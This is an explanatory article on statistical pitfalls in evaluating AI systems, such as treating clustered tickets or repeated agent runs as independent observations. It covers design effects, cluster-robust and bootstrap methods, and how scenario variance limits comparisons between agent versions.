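# Statistical errors in evaluating deployed AI systems: repeated runs, before-and-after comparisons and control groups

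## What these evaluations compare and what a significance test assumes

An evaluation of a deployed AI system measures whether the system changes some outcome once people use it in their ordinary work. The outcome might be the minutes a hospital's doctors spend writing notes, the electricity a building's cooling plant uses, or the share of a software company's bugs that an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) fixes. The evaluator averages the outcome under two conditions and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would easily produce, often with a t-test or an analysis of variance (ANOVA), two standard methods for comparing averages.

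Both methods require independent observations. An observation is one recorded value of the outcome, such as the minutes an employee took to close one support ticket. Two observations in a group are independent if knowing how far one is from the group's true average doesn't help predict how far the other is. Records from a working organisation are rarely independent. One nurse writes hundreds of notes in her own style, and a building that is hot at two o'clock is usually still hot at three. An evaluator who runs a t-test on such records as though they were independent can report near-certainty about a difference that chance could easily have produced.

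### Three comparisons

The easiest comparison is between results from before and after the launch. The organisation needs no second group of people, and its own records usually contain the figures. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, observe that researchers often report this comparison when they cannot run a randomised trial, for instance because a partner organisation objects to randomisation.

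Alternatively, the evaluator compares people, sites or cases that have the system with others that do not. If both groups are measured over the same period, the group without the system is a concurrent control. People use "baseline" both for this group and for earlier measurements of the same participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises this usage because an earlier measurement cannot replace a randomised control group.

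Developers who swap the model inside an agent or rewrite the software around it instead want to know whether the new version does better or worse than the old one. They usually have each version attempt the same fixed set of test situations, called scenarios, several times, because a language model's output varies by chance. Each attempt is a run. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) includes a check in which the same agent runs repeatedly with nothing changed, so that only this randomness can change the results.

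A randomised controlled trial would often give a better answer. The evaluator randomly chooses who gets the system, so on average the groups with and without it differ in nothing else. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to explore experimental methods first, but recognises that random assignment is sometimes impossible, for example because an organisation has already given everyone the tool. Trials can also be too slow. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time the hospital may be running a different model.

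These reasons are good, but evaluators can rely on them too readily. Because AI tools are digital, an organisation can control who gets access and when more easily than it could with, say, a new building. The UK guidance suggests randomising the date on which each person gets the tool, so that everyone eventually gets it.

Medicine has the longest record of such choices. The *Systematic review of clinical decision support interventions* (2013) found that 61 of 78 studies of software that advises clinicians used some form of before-and-after design, and only 12 were randomised trials. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of AI advice in live use, six of them randomised. The higher share of randomised trials does not establish progress, because Taj and colleagues excluded studies that had no comparator,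 so their count cannot show how many hospitals still rely on a plain before-and-after figure. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, and three of those four were not randomised.

### From a standard deviation to a p-value

In an invented example, a company has forty support staff, twenty of whom have an AI assistant. Each person closes 500 tickets, so each group supplies 10,000 observations. The mean time per ticket is 29 minutes with the assistant and 30 minutes without it.

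Individual tickets vary much more than that. The standard deviation, which measures their spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 20 minutes in both groups, so the variance, which is its square, is 400.

The standard error describes the spread of an estimate, such as a mean, where the standard deviation describes the spread of single tickets. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n. Each group's mean therefore has a standard error of 20/√10,000, or 0.2 minutes. The uncertainties of both means feed into the difference between them, and the two-sample t statistic divides the difference by its combined standard error. In the form that MathWorld's *Two-Sample t-Test* gives, and with no difference as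 the hypothesis under test, it is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is a group's mean, s² its variance and n its number of observations. For the support desk the bottom line is √(400/10,000 + 400/10,000) = 0.283 minutes. The top line is 30 − 29 = 1 minute. So t = 1/0.283 = 3.54, which means that the gap between the groups is about three and a half times the distance that chance typically produces.

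*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic, here t, at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the test holds, including the assumption of no effect. For t = 3.54 and groups of this size, p is about 0.0004, so under those assumptions a gap of a minute or more in either direction would occur about four times in 10,000. The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 1.55 minutes. If evaluators repeated the study many times, and every assumption held each time, 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

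Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. This threshold sets the false-positive rate at 5%, so if the assistant had no effect and all the other assumptions held, 5% of trials would still give a significant result.

Greenland and colleagues put two common misreadings of p-values near the top of their list. The p-value of 0.0004 is not the probability that the assistant makes no difference, because the calculation assumes that it makes none. Nor does a large p-value show that there is no effect, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, takes the second point into account in its verdicts. A new version fails if the drop in its pass rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It passes only if the drop is not significant and the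 test had enough runs to detect a real one. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

### Analysis of variance

A t-test compares two means. An evaluator with three or more groups, such as staff with no assistant, staff with an old assistant and staff with a new one, would normally use a one-way ANOVA. Its test statistic, F, is the ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them. If the groups differ only by chance, both variances estimate the same quantity and F should be near 1. A much larger F means that the group means are further apart than expected from the scatter within the groups.

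With two groups of equal size, ANOVA and the t-test are the same test. The overall mean at the support desk is 29.5 minutes, and each group's mean is 0.5 minutes from it. To get the between-group variance, the analyst squares those distances, adds them (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5), divides by the number of groups minus one (1), and multiplies by the 10,000 observations in each group, which gives 5,000. The within-group variance is 400, so F is 5,000/400 = 12.5. This is the square of the t-statistic, 3.54, and the p-value is again about 0.0004. Running both tests on two groups therefore adds no confirmation.

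### Where independence enters

Both calculations depend heavily on n. In the t-test it sits under the square root, and in ANOVA it multiplies the between-group variance. The rule that produces s/√n is a rule about adding up errors. When observations are independent, one ticket's unusually long time tends to offset another's unusually short one, and the average settles down as tickets accumulate. In general, the variance of a mean is

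(sum of all the variances + sum of all the covariances) / n²

where a covariance measures how far two observations tend to err in the same direction. Independence makes every covariance zero. What remains is n variances divided by n², or s²/n, and its square root is the standard error. If tickets from the same person tend to be slow together or fast together, their covariances are positive, the true variance of the mean is larger than s²/n, and the formula gives too small a standard error.

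Suppose an analyst duplicates the support desk's data so that the file holds ten copies of each row. The means and the standard deviation stay the same, but n rises from 10,000 to 100,000 per group, the standard error falls from 0.283 to 0.089, and t rises to 11.2, even though the copies add no information about the assistant. This happens because statistical software takes n from the number of rows in the file and cannot distinguish new evidence from repeated information.

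When observations are independent, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. For the same reason, detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs of each agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 runs to detect an improvement of one point, at the usual significance threshold and with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

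The textbook t-test also assumes that the populations have equal variances and that their values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Online Statistics Education's *Difference between 2 Means*, a text from a project that David Lane led at Rice University, says that small or moderate departures from these two assumptions do little harm. It tells readers not to violate the independence assumption, which means that each subject should provide only one value.

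The worked example in that text follows the rule, because each of its 17 female and 17 male students gave only one rating, on a seven-point scale, of how wrong they thought animal research was. The means were 5.35 and 3.88, the standard error of the difference was 0.58, t was 2.53 and p was 0.016. That difference is nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. The difference at the support desk is only one-twentieth of a standard deviation, but its p-value is about forty times smaller, entirely because the formula uses a sample size of 10,000.

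Whether to believe the support-desk result depends on whether its 10,000 tickets can be treated as 10,000 independent observations. Twenty people closed those tickets, and one may type quickly, another may handle all the billing disputes, and a third may work the night shift, when the hard cases arrive. The ordinary t-test is close to right if such differences are negligible, but if they are large, 500 tickets from one person carry far less information than 500 independent observations. The means and the standard deviation don't show how large the differences are, because they leave out who closed which ticket. The same problem can arise with measurements taken in sequence, such as a building's hourly energy use, because neighbouring hours tend to resemble each other.

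### False certainty and biased comparisons

If the calculated standard error is too small, the one-minute difference may still be a fair estimate of what the assistant does, but the margin of error around it is too narrow, and evaluators may mistake chance differences for real ones. For example, if the true standard error is twice the calculated one, an evaluator who tests at the 0.05 threshold will report an effect in about 33% of the cases where there is none.

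A biased comparison measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the support manager gave the assistant to her twenty quickest people. The one-minute gap could then be real, and could appear again next year, even if the assistant had no effect. Collecting more tickets would not help, because it would shrink the standard error without removing the bias.

Each of the three comparisons can go wrong in its own way. For before-and-after designs, Wilder and Zhou describe a hypothetical organisation whose results were already improving when it launched its system. The average after the launch is better than the average before it but worse than the earlier trend predicted, so the system apparently did harm. Comparisons of users with non-users often go wrong because of who decides when the system is used. In the Stanford study *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, senior doctors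 decided visit by visit whether to use an AI scribe, which is software that drafts the clinical note from a recording of the conversation. If they tended to use it for, say, simpler visits, the difference in writing time would partly come from the visits being simpler. Developers who run both versions of an agent on identical scenarios avoid most of this bias, and their main risk is getting the standard error wrong.

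Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. If the support manager had chosen at random which staff got the assistant, the comparison would be fair, but an analyst who treated all 20,000 tickets as independent could still be far too confident in the result. Likewise, a correct standard error would not remove the bias from comparing quick staff with slow staff.

A very small p-value indicates that the data fit the test's assumptions badly, but it does not show which assumption is wrong (Greenland and colleagues). In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians who tried a scribe spent a median of 20.2 minutes per appointment in the patient record system, down from 22.2 minutes in the three months before. Clinicians without the scribe also improved, from 24.2 to 23.8 minutes. That 24-second change had a p-value of 0.001, although the middle half of their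 baseline appointments ranged from 14.6 to 37.4 minutes. Perhaps something else at the clinics changed, in which case a plain before-and-after comparison would overstate the scribe's effect. Or perhaps the standard error was too small, because appointments with the same clinician resemble one another.

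## Counting independent observations when records share a person or a site

At the support desk, each employee either had the assistant or did not, so all 500 of her tickets came under the same condition. An evaluator should therefore count people, not tickets. In general, the unit of analysis, the thing counted as one independent observation, should be the smallest thing that could separately have received either condition. The unit would be the team if the company had given the assistant to whole teams, or the ticket if software had switched the assistant on or off at random for each incoming ticket.

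People often choose a unit that is too small because their data file has a row for every record. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a computer network once, records the delays of a million packets and calculates a standard error with n = 1,000,000. All the packets went through the same simulated network under the same random conditions, so the student has one unit, observed a million times. Repeated runs of one scenario by an AI agent raise the same problem.

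Sometimes the right unit is larger than the one the evaluator assigned. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, advise researchers never to group data more finely than the level of assignment, and to consider larger groups unless they are sure that assignment was random. If a study supposedly assigned a teaching method classroom by classroom, but head teachers may have influenced the choice, grouping the data by school is safer. This leaves fewer units and usually widens the confidence interval.

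### Pseudoreplication

Counting related observations as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert coined the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). He examined 176 experiments and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

His definition includes experiments that have enough units but whose records the analyst pools, as at the support desk. Hurlbert's invented example is a study of whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles. In two plots open to foxes, 63% and 56% of the voles are male, and in two fenced plots 60% and 43% are. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, a significant difference on a standard test. But the result depends on one fenced plot, which supplied 227 of the 252 voles caught behind fences. Averaging one figure per plot gives 59.5% and 51.5%, a difference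 smaller than its standard error.

Sometimes each condition has only one unit. If a company gives an assistant to its Leeds office and compares that office with its York office, it has two units, however many tickets they close. Treating each ticket as an independent unit would repeat a mistake that Ronald Fisher, who invented ANOVA, made in 1923, when he tested the effect of manure on potatoes in a field with all the manure on one half. Hurlbert finds the same error in studies that measure one unit repeatedly and count each date as a new unit.

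Collecting more records makes the error worse. Hurlbert imagines a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. With 10 samples from each half, a t-test finds a significant difference 9% of the time, and with 30 samples 16% of the time. With 300, the same calculation gives about 86%. The halves do differ, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the herbicide caused the difference. If she had sprayed small plots chosen at random across the field, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 5% however many plots she used.

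Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Records from the same person need not be correlated, and evaluators can work out from the data how correlated they are and how much precision is lost as a result.

### The design effect

A cluster is a group of observations that share something, such as a person or a site. Suppose a ticket's time is the sum of the overall mean, an amount specific to the person who closed it, and an amount specific to that ticket. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. It is also the correlation between two tickets closed by the same person, because the personal amount is the only source of variation they share.

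Now take k clusters of m observations each, so that n = km, and let every observation have variance s². In the earlier formula for the variance of a mean, the n variances add up to ns². Each observation also has m − 1 others in its own cluster, and its covariance with each of them is ρs². Its covariance with observations in other clusters is zero. So

variance of the mean = [ns² + n(m − 1)ρs²] / n² = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

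The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

Suppose the intraclass correlation at the support desk is 0.05. Differences between people then account for 20 of the total variance of 400, so people's long-run averages have a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, and each group's 10,000 tickets carry as much information as about 385 independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises from 0.283 to 0.283 × √25.95 = 1.44 minutes, t falls from 3.54 to 0.69, and p rises from 0.0004 to about 0.49. The one-minute gap could easily arise by chance. If the assistant had no effect, the ordinary t-test would still give a significant difference about 70% of the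 time.

Even much smaller correlations matter when clusters are this large:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective tickets per group | Standard error (minutes) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 3.54 |
| 0.001 | 1.50 | 6,671 | 0.35 | 2.89 |
| 0.01 | 5.99 | 1,669 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 25.95 | 385 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 50.90 | 196 | 2.02 | 0.50 |

An analyst can estimate the intraclass correlation by running an ANOVA on one group, with each person as a category. If B is the between-person mean square, W the within-person mean square and m the number of records per person, the estimate is (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W). At the support desk, B would be about 10,380 and W about 380, which gives 0.05.

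*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives a more general version of the design effect, which multiplies ρ by a second correlation that measures how similar the assigned conditions are within a cluster. At the support desk this correlation is 1, because all of a person's tickets have the same condition. If software assigned the assistant to each ticket at random, the correlation would be about 0 and the design effect about 1, even though one person's tickets would still resemble each other. The unit of analysis therefore depends on how the evaluator assigns the conditions.

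Cameron and Miller also describe an influential example by the economist Brent Moulton, who studied the earnings of 18,946 Americans in 49 state groups. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the correct standard errors for state-level factors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

Unequal cluster sizes increase the design effect. The formula then adds the variance of the cluster sizes, divided by their mean, to m − 1. If half the support staff closed 200 tickets each and the other half 800, the average would still be 500, but the design effect would rise from 25.95 to 34.95.

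### The ASOS study

Liu and McCoy (2022), in *Analysing e-Commerce A/B Tests with Dependent Data*, measured this inflation in records from ASOS, an online fashion retailer. Online retailers test changes to their sites by randomly dividing customers between two versions, so the customer is the unit, but many of their usual measures are averages over purchases. The data covered two months of 2022 on one mobile platform, with about 4 million customers, 10 million transactions and 33 million items.

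Liu and McCoy estimated the true standard errors with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by resampling its data. They resampled whole customers, each with all of their purchases, 500 times and calculated the average each time. The standard deviation of the 500 averages was their estimate of the standard error. Over a 30-day window, it was 1.40 times the ordinary standard error for the average value of a basket, 1.95 times for the number of items in a basket, and 3.70 times for the average price of an item. For the average price of an item, a test at the 0.05 threshold that used the ordinary standard error would find an effect in about 60% of trials of a change that did nothing.

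A ratio of 3.70 means a design effect of 13.7. The average customer bought only about eight items over the full two months. If every customer had bought exactly eight, the design effect could not have exceeded eight, even if each customer had always paid the same price. So some customers must have bought far more than others, and their purchases strongly affect the average.

Liu and McCoy also found that the bootstrap standard error sometimes stopped falling as the window grew longer, and in some cases rose again. They think the likely reason is that returning customers kept buying, which created more and larger clusters. They warn against extending a test solely to collect more responses, because the result may not become more precise. Similarly, doubling the number of tickets per person at the support desk would raise each group's effective sample size only from 385 to 393, and no number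 of tickets from twenty people could raise it above 400. Doubling the number of people would raise it to 771.

### One average per cluster

The simplest remedy, which Krishnamachari recommends as the safe default, is to average the records in each cluster and run the ordinary t-test on the averages. The support desk would have 40 averages, one for each person, with a standard deviation of about 4.56 minutes in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(4.56²/20 + 4.56²/20) = 1.44 minutes, so t is 0.69 and p is about 0.49, as before. The analyst doesn't need to know the intraclass correlation, because the spread of the averages already reflects it.

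The 500 tickets per person are still useful, because they make each person's average more precise. Hurlbert points out that more elaborate analyses, such as a nested ANOVA, are no better at detecting an effect and are easier to get wrong. The method gives each person equal weight, so if some people close far more tickets than others, the result describes the average employee, not the average ticket. It also makes it awkward to adjust for features of individual tickets, such as their subject.

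### Cluster-robust standard errors

Analysts who want to keep every record can use cluster-robust standard errors. They estimate the effect in the usual way, typically with a regression, and change only how they calculate its uncertainty. For a group's mean, each ticket's residual is the difference between its time and the mean. The analyst sums each person's residuals, squares each sum, adds the squares and divides by n², where n is the number of tickets in the group. The standard error is the square root of the result. A person's positive and negative residuals largely cancel if her tickets are independent, but they accumulate if she is consistently slow, which increases the standard error. The analyst doesn't need to know how records within a cluster are correlated, but must assume that different clusters are independent.

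The method works well when there are many clusters of similar size. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small, because the residuals are measured from an average that the same clusters helped to determine. The extreme case is a study in which only one person has the assistant. Her residuals are differences from her own average, so they add up to zero and she contributes nothing to the calculated uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues say that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

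In simulations that Cameron and Miller report, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 6.8% with 30 clusters, 11.8% with 10 and 20.8% with 5. These tests used 1.96 as the threshold for t, which is right only for very large samples. With few clusters, the standard error is a rough estimate, so t is more often large by chance. Analysts therefore usually take the threshold from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, which raises it to 2.26 for 10 clusters and 2.78 for 5.

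This helps, but it doesn't correct the standard error or account for unequal clusters or how many clusters received the system. No fixed number of clusters is enough in every case. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones.

### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap that Liu and McCoy used is another way to keep every record. It also struggles with few clusters, since some resamples may contain almost none that had the system. The wild cluster bootstrap avoids this by keeping every cluster and changing only its outcomes. It has four steps:

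1. Fit a model that assumes the system has no effect, and calculate the residuals.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin. On heads, leave its residuals alone, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them. Add them back to the model's predictions to create a new set of outcomes.
3. Calculate t for the new data, using cluster-robust standard errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999. The p-value is the share of these t values that are further from zero than the real one.

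Each artificial dataset keeps the correlation within clusters but contains no effect. Its standard errors also tend to be too small in the same way as the real ones, so comparing the real t with the artificial ones is fairer than comparing it with a textbook threshold. With very few clusters, the coin tosses produce few distinct results. Five clusters give at most 16 different absolute values of t, so even the most extreme result shows only that p is below 1/16 (0.0625). Drawing each cluster's multiplier from six values instead of two reduces this problem.

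The choice of method can decide whether a result counts as significant. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) reanalyses a study of 627 students in 12 economics classes. Some students in four of the classes heard from successful women who had majored in economics, and these students were about 14 percentage points more likely to take another economics course. The usual cluster-robust method, with the t distribution and 11 degrees of freedom, gave p = 0.021. A jackknife, which recalculates the effect with each class left out in turn, gave p = 0.055. Versions of the wild cluster bootstrap gave p-values between 0.033 and 0.044.

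MacKinnon then tested the methods on an invented treatment, assigned at random to students in the same four classes. The usual method found a significant effect 18.7% of the time, the jackknife 9.3%, and one version of the wild cluster bootstrap 6.1%. He recommends the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap over the usual method unless there are many clusters of similar size. He also warns that when very few clusters receive the treatment, some versions of the bootstrap find too many effects and others too few.

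## Testing with a few scenarios run many times

When an agent attempts the same scenario many times, the scenario is a cluster and its runs are the related observations within it. Developers who compare two versions of an agent usually run both on every scenario, so a hard scenario lowers both scores and its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. The improvement can still vary between scenarios. A new version of a customer-service agent might be much better at issuing refunds but slightly worse at changing addresses, and running the refund scenario a thousand more times would not measure how its handling of addresses changed.

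Repeated runs do measure how consistently an agent performs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average score as one that fails different tasks each time. Users can avoid giving the consistent agent the tasks it fails, but they cannot predict which tasks the other will fail. One agent in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

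Repeating a test cannot expose a fault that affects every run. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a fault in tests on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's scoring function set a database to the state that the correct actions would have produced, and did not change it back. Chen's software scored each run again after the session ended, so it often compared the correct answer with itself. Correcting the fault reduced the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent came top.

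### Scenario variance and run variance

Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of an agent on S scenarios, with R runs of each version on each scenario. Every scenario has a true improvement, which is the difference between the two versions' long-run success rates on it. Let V₁ be the variance of these true improvements between scenarios. Let V₂ be the run-to-run variance of the difference between one run of the new version and one run of the old version on the same scenario. If the scenarios are a random sample and the runs are independent, then

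variance of the average difference = V₁/S + V₂/(S × R)

Averaging R runs divides V₂ by R, so each scenario's measured improvement has a variance of V₁ + V₂/R. Averaging over S scenarios then divides this variance by S. More scenarios reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second, so adding runs cannot reduce the variance below V₁/S.

In an invented example, a company runs an old and a new agent 50 times each on four scenarios:

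| Scenario | Old agent's successes | New agent's successes | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 25 | 40 | +30 |
| Lost parcel | 30 | 38 | +16 |
| Address change | 35 | 32 | −6 |
| Billing query | 30 | 34 | +8 |
| All runs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | +12 |

An analyst who pools the runs would calculate a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.72 × 0.28/200) = 0.047. The difference of 0.12 is 2.55 times the standard error. This ratio, called z, gives a p-value of about 0.01 under the normal distribution.

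A paired t-test uses one number per scenario, the improvement. The four improvements have a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 15.1, so the standard error is 15.1/√4 = 7.5 points and t is 1.59. With four scenarios there are 3 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval extends from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 36.

The same data give estimates of both variances. The variation among runs of the same scenario implies that V₂ is about 0.44, so the second term is 0.44/200 = 0.0022. The total variance is 0.075², or 0.0057, which leaves about 0.0035 for the first term. V₁ is therefore about 0.014, and the true improvements have a standard deviation of about 12 points. With these estimates, the formula gives the standard error for other designs:

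| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Runs per version | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 6.1 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4 |

With 200 runs per version, the company would get a more precise estimate by running 40 scenarios five times each than by running four scenarios 50 times each. Even unlimited runs on four scenarios would be less precise. Using only four scenarios also raises the threshold for significance, because t must exceed 3.18 with 3 degrees of freedom. The average improvement would have to be about 19 points to be significant, even with unlimited runs.

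Extra runs per scenario make the pooled test give more false positives. If the new agent were no better on average, but its improvement varied between scenarios by 12 points, the pooled test would find a significant difference in about 22% of comparisons with 50 runs per scenario and about 63% with 500.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for a single model's score on a set of questions. In his example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He also warns against removing run variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time,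 always choosing the likelier answer raises its score on that question to 100%. If it gets the question right 40% of the time, its score falls to zero. In Miller's example, this turns run variance into between-question variance, which triples and which more runs cannot reduce.

### The yardstick in an analysis of variance

ANOVA can produce the same false certainty if the analyst divides by the wrong variance. In a two-way ANOVA of the four scenarios, the difference between the two agents' averages has a mean square of 1.44. The system-by-scenario interaction, which measures how much the improvement differs from scenario to scenario, has a mean square of 0.567. The variation between runs of the same agent on the same scenario has a mean square of 0.221.

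Dividing the mean square for agents by the run-to-run mean square gives F = 1.44/0.221 = 6.5 and a p-value of about 0.01, the same as the pooled test. Dividing it by the interaction mean square gives F = 1.44/0.567 = 2.54, which is the square of the paired t-statistic, 1.59, and p is again about 0.21. The interaction is the right comparison if the company wants to generalise beyond these scenarios. When improvements vary between scenarios, the choice of scenarios affects the gap between the agents' averages. The interaction mean square includes that variation, unlike the run-to-run mean square.

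Some analysts first test whether the interaction is significant and drop it if it is not. Here that test gives F = 0.567/0.221 = 2.57, with p just above 0.05, so these analysts would drop the interaction and get the p-value of 0.01 again. But a test with only four scenarios has little power to detect an interaction, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is none.

When each system attempts each question only once, the analyst can't make this mistake. The variation left over after removing the systems' averages and the questions' difficulty contains both the interaction and the run-to-run noise. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, used this leftover variation as the error term to compare six models on 1,497 shared questions, and found F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005. An ANOVA that ignored which question each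 answer belonged to gave F = 2.90 and p = 0.013. The correct error term gave a stronger result because it excluded the large differences in difficulty between questions.

### Fixed scenarios or a sample of scenarios

The pooled test is appropriate if the question concerns only these four scenarios. Each run could have used either agent, so the run is the unit of analysis. Anyone who repeated the test would use the same four scenarios, so variation between them would add no uncertainty, and the new agent's 12-point advantage would have a standard error of about 4.7 points. Statisticians call such scenarios fixed. If the company wants to know how the agent will handle next month's customers, the four scenarios represent many others, so they are random and the paired t-test is appropriate.

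*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

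Psychologists had this argument decades earlier. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973 to describe what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two researchers compare nouns with verbs on a language task, each using a different random selection of words. They find statistically significant differences in opposite directions. Each result may well hold for the words the researcher chose, but the fallacy is to extend it to nouns and verbs in general.

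A claim about future use does not justify the narrower interval, although the main objection to treating scenarios as random is fair. Developers usually write the scenarios or pick cases that seem important, rather than drawing them at random, and Miller describes the population behind a set of questions as hypothetical. But hand-picked scenarios may be easier or tidier than real requests, which adds a risk of bias to the uncertainty about sampling. The exception is a company that has chosen scenarios to cover its main types of request in known proportions, since it may know more than it would learn from a random sample.

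The interval that treats scenarios as a sample is therefore safer for a decision about deployment. The fixed interval suits a narrower purpose, such as checking that an update has not broken a list of functions that the agent must perform. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' use of a second language, a reliability coefficient rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the analysis treated its three rating models as fixed, but the higher figure describes only those three models. The tutorial advises researchers to state which claim they are making. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks, reports run-to-run variance separately from an interval obtained by resampling the tasks.

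### How much agents vary from run to run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured run-to-run variation by running several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. One pair was identical for the first 93 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). In one run the agent then looked for the faulty code in a single file and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

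The recommended numbers of runs come from the standard deviation of an agent's score between complete passes through the 500 tasks, for which the median was about 1.5 points. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the number of passes for each agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / improvement)²

This gives 9 passes per agent (4,500 attempts) to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 (18,000 attempts) to detect a 1-point improvement. Detecting a 1-point improvement would take 8 passes with the lowest standard deviation in the study, 0.7 points, and 51 with the highest, 1.8 points.

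These counts apply to testing whether one agent scores higher than another on these 500 tasks. They do not show how many tasks an evaluator needs to establish that one agent is better at repairing software. One agent in the study averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between passes. If the 500 tasks are a random sample, the choice of tasks alone gives that average a standard error of about 1.8 points, however many passes the evaluator makes. Comparing two agents on the same tasks would remove only the part of this uncertainty that comes from some tasks being harder than others for both agents.

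Other measurements suggest that much of the variation comes from a minority of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent, *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve operating a computer, and *AgentLens* (2026) used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were expected to vary.

| Source | Tasks | Runs per task | Solved every time | Never solved | Mixed |
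|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 128 | 8 | 10 | 83 | 35 |
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

When nearly every task is solved either every time or never, as in *cua-speedrun*, a second run adds almost no information, and the money is better spent on new tasks. Repeats are more useful for tasks with mixed results. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the researchers reset the software to the same state each time.

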